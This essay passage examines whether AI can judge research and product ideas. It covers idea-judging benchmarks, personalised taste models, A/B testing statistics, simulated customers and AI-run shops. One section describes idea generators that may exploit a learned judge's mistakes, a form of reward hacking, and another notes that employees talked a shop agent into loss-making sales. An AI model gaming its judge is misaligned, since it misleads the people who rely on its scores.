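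Judging soundness is harder when there is only a plan to read. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, extracted 1,099 proposals from machine-learning papers, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They took the right answers from the marks that conference reviewers had given the papers for soundness. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved most of the weak proposals. A stricter prompt told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong:

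| | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 points |
| Strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 points |

A perfect judge would have a difference of 100 points. The strict prompt made the models reject more proposals, both weak and sound, but didn't make them any better at telling the two apart. A research group that used the models to filter proposals would either waste money on bad experiments or lose nearly two-thirds of the good ones.

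The reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some down for flaws that weren't visible in the plans. But the models also approved 64.8% of the proposals that experts judged unsound from the plans alone. Individual models varied widely around the averages. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 had a difference of 39 points, while LLaMA-3.3, an older open model, approved almost everything.

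### Experts who disagree

The editors in the management study barely agreed on which tier each pitch belonged in. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.047. A measure that gives credit for near misses was 0.307, so they roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. On average, only about three editors rated each pitch. With so few raters and so little agreement, their majority vote is a weak baseline for a model to beat.

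It can still be a real achievement. Suppose that for any two ideas there is a fact about which is better, and that each expert gets it right with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If two experts each pick the better of two ideas 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree only 58% of the time, even though both judge better than chance. A model that learns from thousands of such choices can become more reliable than any of the experts by averaging out their random mistakes, but it can't average out the mistakes they share. Gong and colleagues warn, for example, that a model trained on journals' decisions may inherit a bias towards incremental work.

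Disagreement also limits what a test can measure. If one expert supplies the answers and is right 70% of the time, a perfect judge will match the expert only 70% of the time. A test with less disagreement is therefore worth considerable effort, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) aims to provide one for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. After the discussions, the figure was 68% for preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. The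 final test has 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with its answers 77% of the time. By the formula above, a perfect judge would score about 87% if the researchers were all equally reliable.

Recordings of the discussions show why experts disagree. Baig and colleagues give these shares:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
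| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

More than a third of the disagreements came from problems that careful reading, clearer writing or better knowledge of the literature could fix. Experiments could in principle settle another 23%. But about a fifth came from different values, and the assumption behind the formula fails for these. If one researcher cares most about novelty and another about feasibility, neither is mistaken, and averaging their scores produces a compromise that may suit neither. In Simon's terms, a judgment of taste contains both factual and value premises, and a model could get only the factual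 ones right.

The models did badly on this test. The best of the 19, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. That score may be partly luck, since if 19 judges all guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60%. The evidence against luck is that Fable 5's score rose steadily from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

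One cause of the low scores is that the models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, mainly when both proposals answered the same question. They did this despite having the same instructions as the researchers not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right.

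The choice of proposals probably also made the test unusually hard for AI. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and filtered them through several rounds, keeping those it rated best. This removed many proposals whose weaknesses a Claude model could see, and left differences that it had missed or thought unimportant. The human experts didn't have this disadvantage. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that neither side had much chance to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

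These results are compatible with the success of the trained judges. Gong and colleagues' untrained models also performed only moderately, and their trained ones had thousands of examples from the same field. The safety researchers produced far too few preferences for that kind of training. A new field or a small clinic has the same problem, because it does not yet have a long record of choices to learn from.

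### Choosing the next step

Researchers use much of their taste to make small choices, such as which experiment to run after a surprising result. Anthropic argues that these choices matter a great deal, because most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and trying again. It also compared models' suggestions with researchers' choices. The best model's suggestions beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time where the researcher had gone off course, but models' suggestions did so only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well.

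When a researcher has gone off course, almost any different suggestion has a good chance of being better. A model that always proposed something different, without being able to judge when that was wise, could therefore produce a similar contrast.

Suppose a fraction *q* of all the choices in a session are detours, and the two rates apply to the rest of Anthropic's research too. The best model's overall win rate would then be:

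0.64 × *q* + 0.20 × (1 − *q*)

This is more than 50% only if *q* is above 0.68, so the model would choose better overall only if researchers went off course at more than two-thirds of their decisions. Newer models still did better than older ones at the same moments, which is good evidence of progress. Anthropic would need to test a model on random moments to find out whether it should take over these choices. A model doesn't need to be as good to give a second opinion, because a researcher who feels stuck can ask for a suggestion and ignore it if it looks worse than her own plan.

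### Learning one person's taste

If experts differ partly in what they value, a tool for one researcher should learn that researcher's preferences. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, using only 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms.

Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. These scores are the same for everyone, but the system gives each researcher their own set of weights. Suppose proposal A is two points more novel than proposal B but one point less general. A researcher who weights the two criteria equally gets 2 − 1 = +1 and prefers A. One who cares three times as much about generality as novelty gets 2 − 3 = −1 and prefers B. The system can also add rules for cases that fixed weights miss, such as a researcher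 who likes novelty only in certain kinds of proposal.

Fan and colleagues started every researcher with the same average weights and rules, and used the 15 comparisons only to learn how each researcher differed from that average. They learned the average from the verdicts of a panel of language models that could see how each line of research had later turned out. They tested the system on ten further choices by each researcher, giving more weight to choices the researcher was sure about. The average alone scored 0.680 and the personal version scored 0.693, a difference of about one choice out of 70.

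Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so their tastes clearly differ. But 15 comparisons were too few to capture much of that difference, and most of the system's success came from preferences the researchers shared. Showing a language model the 15 comparisons did worse, at 0.479. A separate trial with 20 researchers from several fields compared the personal system with this simpler method. When the two made different suggestions and one drew more engagement, it was the personal system's suggestion 68% of the time. That trial didn't compare the personal system with the average taste.

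Gu and colleagues collected far more data, having two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 research ideas. They trained a separate judge on each person's ratings, then tested whether the judges could pick which of two ideas a researcher had rated higher. For the first researcher's ratings, their own judge was right 76.6% of the time and the other researcher's judge 74.7%. For the second researcher's ratings, their own judge was right 80.0% of the time and the other researcher's judge 74.6%. Judges trained on language models' ratings were right between 46% and 67% of the time. The two researchers' ratings were thus much closer to each other than to the models'. An average of people's ratings may be a good starting point for a new user, but replacing it with an average of language models' ratings is riskier.

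### Optimising ideas against a learned judge

A judge that ranks ideas well may fail once a model is trained to produce ideas that the judge scores highly. The model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards, as happens with other proxy measures of quality. In research, this could be confident wording, fashionable terms or claims about experiments that nobody has run.

Gu and colleagues trained a small model to propose ideas that their personal judges would rate highly. Another model first rewrote each idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording wouldn't raise its score, and the rubric subtracted points for faults such as inventing gaps in earlier research. The two PhD researchers preferred the resulting ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older general model, in 36 of 60 comparisons. That is encouraging, but chance alone would produce a result at least this good about one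 time in 13.

They also tested what happens without each precaution. For this they used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of a human researcher. Terra had supplied the ratings for the judge, and it now compared the ideas of the full system with those of weaker versions:

| Part left out | Comparisons won by the full system, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Rubric for quality | 69 |
| Judge of personal taste | 51 |
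| Neutral rewriting | 45 |

Training on Terra's learned taste without the rubric produced ideas that Terra itself usually rejected. We would expect this if the generator had exploited the judge's mistakes, but it isn't proof, because Gu and colleagues didn't report whether these ideas were worse than the untrained model's. The rubric also covers novelty and feasibility, which Terra rates too, so removing it took away useful guidance as well as protection against exploitation. Still, the result shows that a judge with decent accuracy on existing ideas isn't enough on its own to train a good generator.

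The evaluation of Tong and colleagues' idea generator has a related weakness. Three models other than the judge compared its ideas, which guards against faults peculiar to that judge but not against faults that language models share. Ho and colleagues, for example, found that most of the models they tested readily approved weak proposals. To check for such shared faults, people would have to rate the ideas or, better still, carry some of them out.

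The danger is much smaller when a judge only sorts ideas that people have already written. Nobody wrote the twenty proposals on the manager's list to score well with the judge, so a moderately accurate ranking is likely to help. The judge becomes less reliable once people know about it and write their proposals to suit it. If journals used such judges to sort submissions, their future decisions would partly reflect the judges' preferences. A new judge trained on those decisions would then learn some of its predecessor's mistakes as if they were the field's opinion.

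An organisation can limit this by sometimes pursuing an idea that the judge ranked low. Otherwise it will see results only for the ideas the judge ranked high, and won't find out which rejected ideas were good. The clinic could spend most of its money on the two improvements at the top of the list and a little on one picked at random from the rest. This is practical when an agent can build a trial version in an afternoon, but much less so when a laboratory needs three years to test an idea.

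## Can AI decide which products people want?

A company that launches a product usually learns within a few years whether enough customers will pay for it, whereas researchers can disagree for decades about whether an idea was worth pursuing. Sales therefore test product decisions, but the results come late and rarely show which decision was wrong. These decisions are becoming more urgent because coding agents have made software much cheaper to build.

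### The product management bottleneck

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who runs the start-up builder AI Fund, argues that deciding what to make is now the slow step in making software. He calls this the product management bottleneck. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, he says it is worst in early-stage projects, and that he increasingly values product managers who understand users well enough to decide quickly.

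Briefly's *Andrew Ng says the real bottleneck in AI startups isn't coding* quotes Ng's reasoning. When a prototype took three weeks to build, waiting another week for users' reactions mattered little. Now that a prototype can take a day, the same wait can fill 88% of the cycle (7 of 8 days), up from 25% (7 of 28 days).

The effect is much weaker for finished software. In slides for a Stanford course, Ng estimates that AI makes prototypes ten times faster to build but production software only about 50% faster, and he puts a question mark after the second figure. If a team spends two weeks deciding what to build and 12 weeks building it, a 50% speedup cuts the building time to eight weeks and raises the share of time spent deciding from 14% to 20%. Agents have improved since Ng made the slides, so that share is probably higher now.

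Most of the evidence for the bottleneck is anecdotal. Ng reports in another letter, *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, that some teams have gone from about eight engineers per product manager to as few as one. HackerNoon quotes him on a team that asked for two product managers per engineer. Jon Noronha, co-founder of the presentation-software company Gamma, told Atlassian that Gamma has four engineers per product manager, where the rule of thumb used to be ten. Johnson writes in *Product is the bottleneck* that engineers at the travel company Tern now work so fast that product decisions hold them back.

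Falling ratios fit Ng's claim, but they would also fall if companies simply needed fewer engineers. Ng adds that design, marketing and legal review have become bottlenecks too, so deciding what to build may be one of several steps that haven't sped up.

Some of those making the claim gain from it. BestHub traces Ng's observation to his work at AI Fund, which creates new companies, and he publishes his letters through DeepLearning.AI, which sells courses. Atlassian sells planning tools such as Jira and describes deciding what to build as the problem it "has always been in the business of solving". They may still be right, since they see a lot of teams at work, but none of them gives measurements of how long teams waited for product decisions before and after getting coding agents.

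Even if choosing what to build is the slowest step in developing a product, that wouldn't mean people must do it, since companies have the most reason to automate their slowest step.

### Five ways to check a product decision

Suppose the company that supplies the clinic's booking software is thinking of adding a waiting list, which would offer patients an earlier slot when somebody cancels. It can check the idea in several ways, each slower and more expensive than the last:

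| Check | Typical delay | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers | Minutes | What a model predicts people would say | Whatever the model gets wrong, plus everything a survey misses |
| Survey | Days or weeks | What people say they want | The difference between what people say and what they do |
| A/B test | Weeks or months | What people do with a working version | Slow effects, and choices the company can't try on only some users |
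| Sales | Months or years | What people pay for | Why they paid, and whether they would have preferred something else |
| Survival of the company | Years | Whether all the decisions together paid off | Which decisions were good |

An A/B test gives each user one of two versions at random, then compares what the two groups do. The London trials of reminder texts worked this way.

A/B tests and surveys can disagree. Gamma's users said they wanted the software to leave their text exactly as they had written it, but in an A/B test they preferred a version that made small improvements in the right places. The version that did what they asked had scored 100% on Gamma's own automatic evaluations. Atlassian concludes from this that human judgment remains irreplaceable. But the A/B test showed that the users' stated wish was misleading, so the story supports testing at least as much as judgment.

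Ng's team couldn't agree which of four features users would like best, so it surveyed about 1,000 users, and the results contradicted his instinct. He still thinks it is usually a mistake to build whatever a survey favours. He prefers to use the results to correct his general understanding of what users want, because that also helps with later decisions, and running a survey before every decision is slow.

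He makes an exception for advertising and product recommendations, which involve more choices than any manager could review. Software already runs the experiments there and acts on the results. Whether this counts as deciding what people want depends on the size of the decision, but it shows that companies will leave questions of preference to AI when feedback is fast and plentiful.

### How many users does a test need?

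Most companies don't have feedback like that. Suppose that 10% of visitors to the supplier's website sign up for a trial, and a new page would raise this to 11%. The number of visitors the company has to show each version is roughly:

visitors per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sign-up rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With these rates, the formula gives:

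7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0979) / 0.0001 ≈ 14,700

The company therefore needs almost 15,000 visitors for each version, or nearly 30,000 in total. The requirement falls quickly for larger improvements:

| True change in sign-ups | Visitors per version | Time needed with 2,000 visitors a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 10.5% | 58,000 | Almost five years |
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 | 15 months |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | Four months |
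| 10% to 15% | 680 | Three weeks |

A website with a million visitors a month could detect the change from 10% to 11% in about a day.

If a small company ran the test anyway with, say, 1,500 visitors per version, it would have only about a 14% chance of detecting the improvement. Any improvement it did detect would appear more than twice as large as it really is, because with so few visitors a difference must be at least 2.2 percentage points to be statistically significant.

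A coding agent can write 20 new versions of the page in an afternoon, but testing them all properly would still take about 300,000 visitors. Testing more versions also makes false alarms more likely. If none of the 20 were better than the old page, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one looked significantly better.

Testing can't settle the biggest decisions, however many visitors there are. The supplier can't have half the company sell to hospitals and the other half sell to family doctors, then compare the results after five years. Even if it could, two halves of one company would be a very small sample. So testing helps least with the large, rare choices that people usually mean by "deciding what to build".

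### Simulated customers

If real customers are scarce, a company can ask a language model to imitate them. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) compares imitated answers with about 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about personal care products. The researchers gave each simulated consumer details such as age and income, and asked how likely, on a scale from 1 to 5, that person was to buy the product.

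The models ranked the products fairly well. The correlation between their average ratings and people's was about 80% of the highest possible, which is below 1 because two groups of people don't agree perfectly either. But the models nearly always answered 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5. On a measure where 1 means identical distributions of answers, GPT-4o scored 0.26 and a Gemini model 0.39. Prompts that encouraged higher ratings made the distributions slightly more realistic but the ranking worse.

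The researchers solved much of the problem by letting the model answer in its own words and then comparing its text with sample answers for each point on the scale. This raised the correlation to about 90% of the possible maximum and the similarity to more than 0.85. Both models are now old, so a company that tried this with a newer model might do better.

The distribution of ratings matters because a company needs to know more than which product ranks first. If people would rate three toothpastes 3.8, 4.0 and 4.4 and a model rates them 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2, the model gets the order right, but the company can't tell whether even the best one is worth launching. A model that rarely gives extreme ratings can also hide a good niche product. Suppose only people who answer 5 buy. A product that everyone rates 3 has no buyers, while one that a fifth of people rate 5 and the rest rate 2 has a lower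 average but sells to one person in five.

This study also tested the model against what people said they would buy, rather than what they bought. A model that matched the surveys perfectly would have repeated any mistakes people made in predicting their own purchases, much as Gamma's users were wrong about their own text.

### Digital twins of real people

Some researchers go further and build "digital twins", language models that are given information about one person and instructed to answer as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The twins predicted the participants' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

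Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built digital twins of members of an American panel from the members' detailed earlier answers, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged about 0.2, which explains only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Detailed personal data helped tell participants apart but did little to improve predictions of a group's average.

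The two results are less contradictory than they look. 85% of a person's own consistency isn't comparable with a correlation of 0.2, because the measures are different. The questions in a social survey are also largely about settled opinions and circumstances, many of which may come up in a two-hour interview. In new experiments, people react to something they haven't discussed before, as they would to a new product. The second study is therefore probably the better guide for product decisions.

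Simulated customers can still help a company choose which ideas to test on real people.

### What happened when AI ran a shop

Predicting survey answers is only part of choosing products. In a few experiments, researchers have given an AI agent the whole job, along with real money, and judged it by whether the business made a profit.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. The first phase lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. The second phase used newer models and better tools, such as software for keeping track of customers, and expanded to vending machines in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that weeks with a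 loss largely disappeared as the second phase went on, although people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal problems.

Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran Project Vend with Anthropic, then gave an AI agent called Luna the harder job of running a shop. The company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and told it to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 with candles, board games, prints and books, including several about the dangers and promise of AI. Luna ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

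By September, Luna had $60,000 left after losing an average of about $8,000 a month. At that rate, the money would run out in spring 2027, two years before the lease ends. Later losses may be smaller, because the early ones include the cost of opening. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGATE who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and concluded that it "doesn't sell anything people want".

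Luna seems to have understood the problem in general terms. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote 13 days after the shop opened, it said that novelty brings people in once and that quality has to bring them back. It also named choosing the stock as one of the things it had to be good at. This understanding evidently wasn't enough for it to find goods that customers would return for.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages everything except making and serving the coffee. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that Mona's early orders included 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to Daily Sabah, about a month after opening, the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its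 original $21,000, having spent much of it on one-time costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the AI matched or exceeded the takings.

Mona makes too few sales to learn much from its mistakes. Ten sales a day is about 300 a month. If the menu has 30 items, each sells about ten times a month on average, and chance alone will often move that number up or down by three. Mona would need many months to find out that one sandwich is a third more popular than another.

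### What the shops can and can't show

The vending machines eventually became profitable and the shops haven't, which fits the idea that AI does better when feedback is fast and there are few options. A vending machine has few products, and a mistake about one of them costs little. But *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a summary of Andon Labs' own account, points out that the shops also pay high rents and staff wages. Those costs could make a shop unprofitable even if its stock is well chosen.

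Many of the agents' mistakes had little to do with taste. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot about it. It recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after the staff of Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a coaster. Better memory and vision would fix these mistakes without making Luna better at choosing products.

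People were also involved in the decisions. They gave the bare instruction to open a profitable shop, and Luna told Sherwood News that it sends major strategic choices, such as changes to opening hours and large purchases, to a human board for approval.

The greatest weakness of these experiments is that nobody gave a human manager the same shops and budgets. Many new shops lose money in their first year. Andon Labs has a human comparison for Vending-Bench, its simulation of a year in the vending business, and in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human score. Later models have kept setting new records. The company says its real shops also run noticeably better with each new model, and it expects them to become profitable. That is plausible given what happened with the vending machines, but the November figures from Stockholm don't show it yet.

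### Would accurate predictions be enough?

If AI learned to predict very accurately what people would buy, it could pick the new flavour of toothpaste that customers want most, without anyone else having to choose. This approach would work less well in other cases.

Demand for a product unlike any other is hard to predict because there are few past choices to learn from. Customers can't judge such a product in advance either, so surveys are as unreliable here as simulations. Testing a cheap prototype is better, because the supplier can let a few clinics try a waiting list instead of predicting how patients will react to it. That works for software, but much less well for a new kind of car or medicine. Someone also has to think of the product before anybody can test it, which takes what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment.

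Products can also change what people want. Suppose the supplier has two designs for its patient app. One is quiet, and 70% of patients like it both at first and later. The other sends frequent health reminders. Only 40% of patients like it at first, but after three months 80% say they would miss it. An AI that accurately predicts first reactions will choose the quiet design, while one that accurately predicts satisfaction after three months will choose the one with reminders.

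Somebody has to decide which preferences count, because people's preferences can change as they use a product. Counting only later satisfaction would reward the supplier for making patients dependent on the app. But some patients who disliked online booking may sincerely come to value it once they are used to it, and counting only first reactions would rule out such things.

Some people build a product because they want it to exist. A doctor might open a practice that gives every patient half an hour because she thinks medicine should be like that. If an AI tells her that 15-minute appointments would bring in twice as much money, she learns what her choice costs, but that doesn't make it a mistake. She still has to attract enough patients to stay open, but beyond that she isn't trying to predict what people want most.

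This point applies to fewer decisions than founders tend to think. Most product managers work for companies whose owners want a profit, so a better forecast of demand is usually a good reason for them to change the plan.

### How often people choose badly

Experienced product teams often build changes that don't achieve their aim. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) found that, among changes designed to improve a particular measure and tested in well-run experiments, only about a third improved it. Defenders of human product sense tend to compare AI with a very good product manager, which is a higher standard than the average one.

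That figure is old and concerns changes to existing products, so it can't be used as a failure rate for new ones. But it does show that AI can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose a team has 90 ideas, of which 30 would work, and an AI filter approves 60% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones. That leaves 18 good ideas and 18 bad ones, so the success rate rises from a third to a half. The team loses 12 good ideas, but this hardly matters if it only has enough users to test ten.

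The same standard should apply to the AI-run shops, and a fair test would be cheap. A company could fill half the slots in a vending machine with products chosen by an AI and the other half with products chosen by a human manager, and swap their positions every week. Both halves would have the same customers and rent. After a few months, the revenue from each half would show whether the AI or the manager better judged what people in that building want to buy, but it wouldn't show which of them could have run the café.

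## Which decisions do people keep even when AI could make them well?

Even if an AI clearly won the vending-machine test, the company could let a person choose the snacks. Being good at a decision doesn't entitle someone to make it. A surgeon usually knows better than a patient whether an operation is wise, but an adult patient can refuse it. Similarly, an expert on tax policy gets one vote, like everyone else.

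Societies often give the right to decide to people who have shown skill, as they do when they license doctors. An AI that makes better decisions weakens a person's claim to that right only if the claim rests on skill.

### Grounds that don't depend on skill

Consent is the most familiar of these grounds. A patient who hates video calls can refuse one, even if a program correctly predicts that she would do better with it than with a visit. But consent protects her choice, which may be to follow the program, and gives the clinic's doctors no right to decide for her. Her refusal can also affect people who never agreed to it, such as another patient who would otherwise have had her appointment slot.

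One reason to leave a decision to a person is that someone can then be held accountable for the result. If the clinic turns away somebody with an urgent problem, the family will want someone to explain, apologise and perhaps lose their job. An AI agent can write an explanation, but it can't lose a medical licence or pay damages. The main objection is that the law can hold the clinic liable whoever or whatever made the decision. Organisations may also keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Accountability is therefore a reason for human decisions only where the person has a real chance to decide differently.

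Some decisions belong to the public. The British government requires GP practices in England to offer online booking, and voters can remove that government. An AI might design a better rule, but the people who dislike it would have had no say. But elected governments already leave interest rates to central banks, and could delegate decisions to an AI on similar terms if they kept the power to take them back. Democratic control can also leave a minority with a worse service than an impartial program would.

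Finally, choosing can be valuable in itself. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if it isn't the best in itself. This is a strong reason to let people choose their own careers and partners, but a weak one to let the practice manager design the timetable, however much she enjoys it, because the timetable affects how long other people wait.

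Leaving a decision to a person leads to worse outcomes when the machine is better at it. In one scenario from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, a doctor's decisions turn out well 75% of the time and a machine's 95%. At those rates, a hospital that kept the doctor would have 200 more bad outcomes per 1,000 decisions. A patient who refuses the machine for herself accepts the added risk, but a hospital board that refuses it for everyone imposes that risk on patients who might have preferred the machine.

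### What people say, and what they do

People are less willing to rely on algorithms when a task seems to be a matter of opinion. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found this in several areas of life in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, which covers four online lab studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. They could also change how objective a task seemed. According to Boston University's summary of the research, more people clicked on an ad for an algorithm's dating advice when the ad presented data as the best way to choose whom to date.

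If a different advertisement is enough to change people's behaviour, they probably don't object on principle. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) explains that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion. That is a belief about ability, which experience could correct.

Everyday behaviour also suggests that people don't reserve matters of taste for themselves. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out that hundreds of millions of people use services that recommend music, and millions use dating sites that find potential partners. In both cases the user loses almost nothing by rejecting a suggestion. People have been more reluctant to use algorithms for medical decisions, where a mistake can do lasting harm.

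Bigman and Gray's nine studies, from 2018, concern decisions about life, death and liberty. In most of them, participants in the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making a decision. They then rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job, from 1 to 5:

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
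| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike (average of a good and a bad outcome) | 3.53 | 1.90 |

The gap remained when the decision turned out well, so participants weren't reacting only to the machine's mistakes. They also rated machines as less able to think and much less able to feel, which statistically accounted for much of the gap. Giving a machine an emotional voice didn't make it significantly more acceptable. But Castelo and colleagues found that making algorithms seem more human in their emotions increased people's use of them for subjective tasks. The results may differ because people find it easier to accept using an algorithm for their own purposes than giving it power over a child's surgery.

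Of 100 people in another study, 64 wanted the doctor to decide on the surgery with the machine's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and four wanted the machine to decide alone.

When participants chose between the machine and the doctor, 7% chose the machine if both had a success rate of 75%, and 72% did if the machine's rate rose to 95%. But when separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, the higher success rate made no significant difference, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. A hospital that only announces its program's success rate may therefore persuade fewer people than one that lets patients choose between the program and a doctor.

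More than a quarter of participants still preferred the less successful doctor. Some may have objected on principle, and others may have doubted the 95% figure. All these choices were hypothetical, and the participants made them years before chatbots became part of daily life.

In a newer survey, Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate the two kinds of objection by asking 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises their 2025 working paper. Participants judged each occupation twice, first with AI as it is now and then with an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. They supported replacing workers with AI in 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

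Most resistance to AI therefore seems to depend on how well it works. But for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, participants rejected AI however good it was, because they saw its use there as wrong in itself.

The study collected 23,570 ratings, according to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Each person rated ten occupations, and each occupation received about 25 ratings, enough to show an overall pattern but too few to place any single occupation precisely. An occupation also involves many decisions, so someone who rejects an AI priest may be happy to let an AI plan the church's calendar.

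The refused occupations involve care, emotion or spiritual guidance, and people may want another person to provide these even if a machine would say the same words. None of these occupations is defined by deciding what to build, and being hard to check doesn't set them apart, since plenty of other work is also hard to check.

### What OpenAI wants its models to leave to people

Developers also influence which decisions people keep by training models to ask, advise or act. The October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how it intends its models to behave, lists five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

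A model's behavior should be based on what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within what OpenAI and developers allow. The model should also use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

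Faithfulness and agency usually support the same action, but they can seem to conflict when a user doesn't want to choose. Suppose the practice manager tells the agent to design the reminder system and stop asking questions. Faithfulness is a reason to get on with the work. Doing so can also respect her agency, because handing over a decision is itself a choice. The agent could settle the details, tell her about the few that affect patients most, and make them easy to change.

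The chain of command also determines only whose instructions count. The clinic's patients give the agent no instructions, although its decisions affect them. Another value in the Spec, care, includes attending to the circumstances of people the work affects, which gives the patients some protection but no say in those decisions.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's new Model Spec changes in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar in philosophy to the old version and complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to help with difficult cases.

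### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that another law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

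If a clinic in the EU used a program that automatically refused to register certain patients, Article 22 of the GDPR could apply. It would not apply to choosing a database index or deciding whether to take online bookings, because neither is a decision about a particular person. The article protects individuals from some automated decisions, including ones a program could make accurately, but it doesn't require that people decide what to build.

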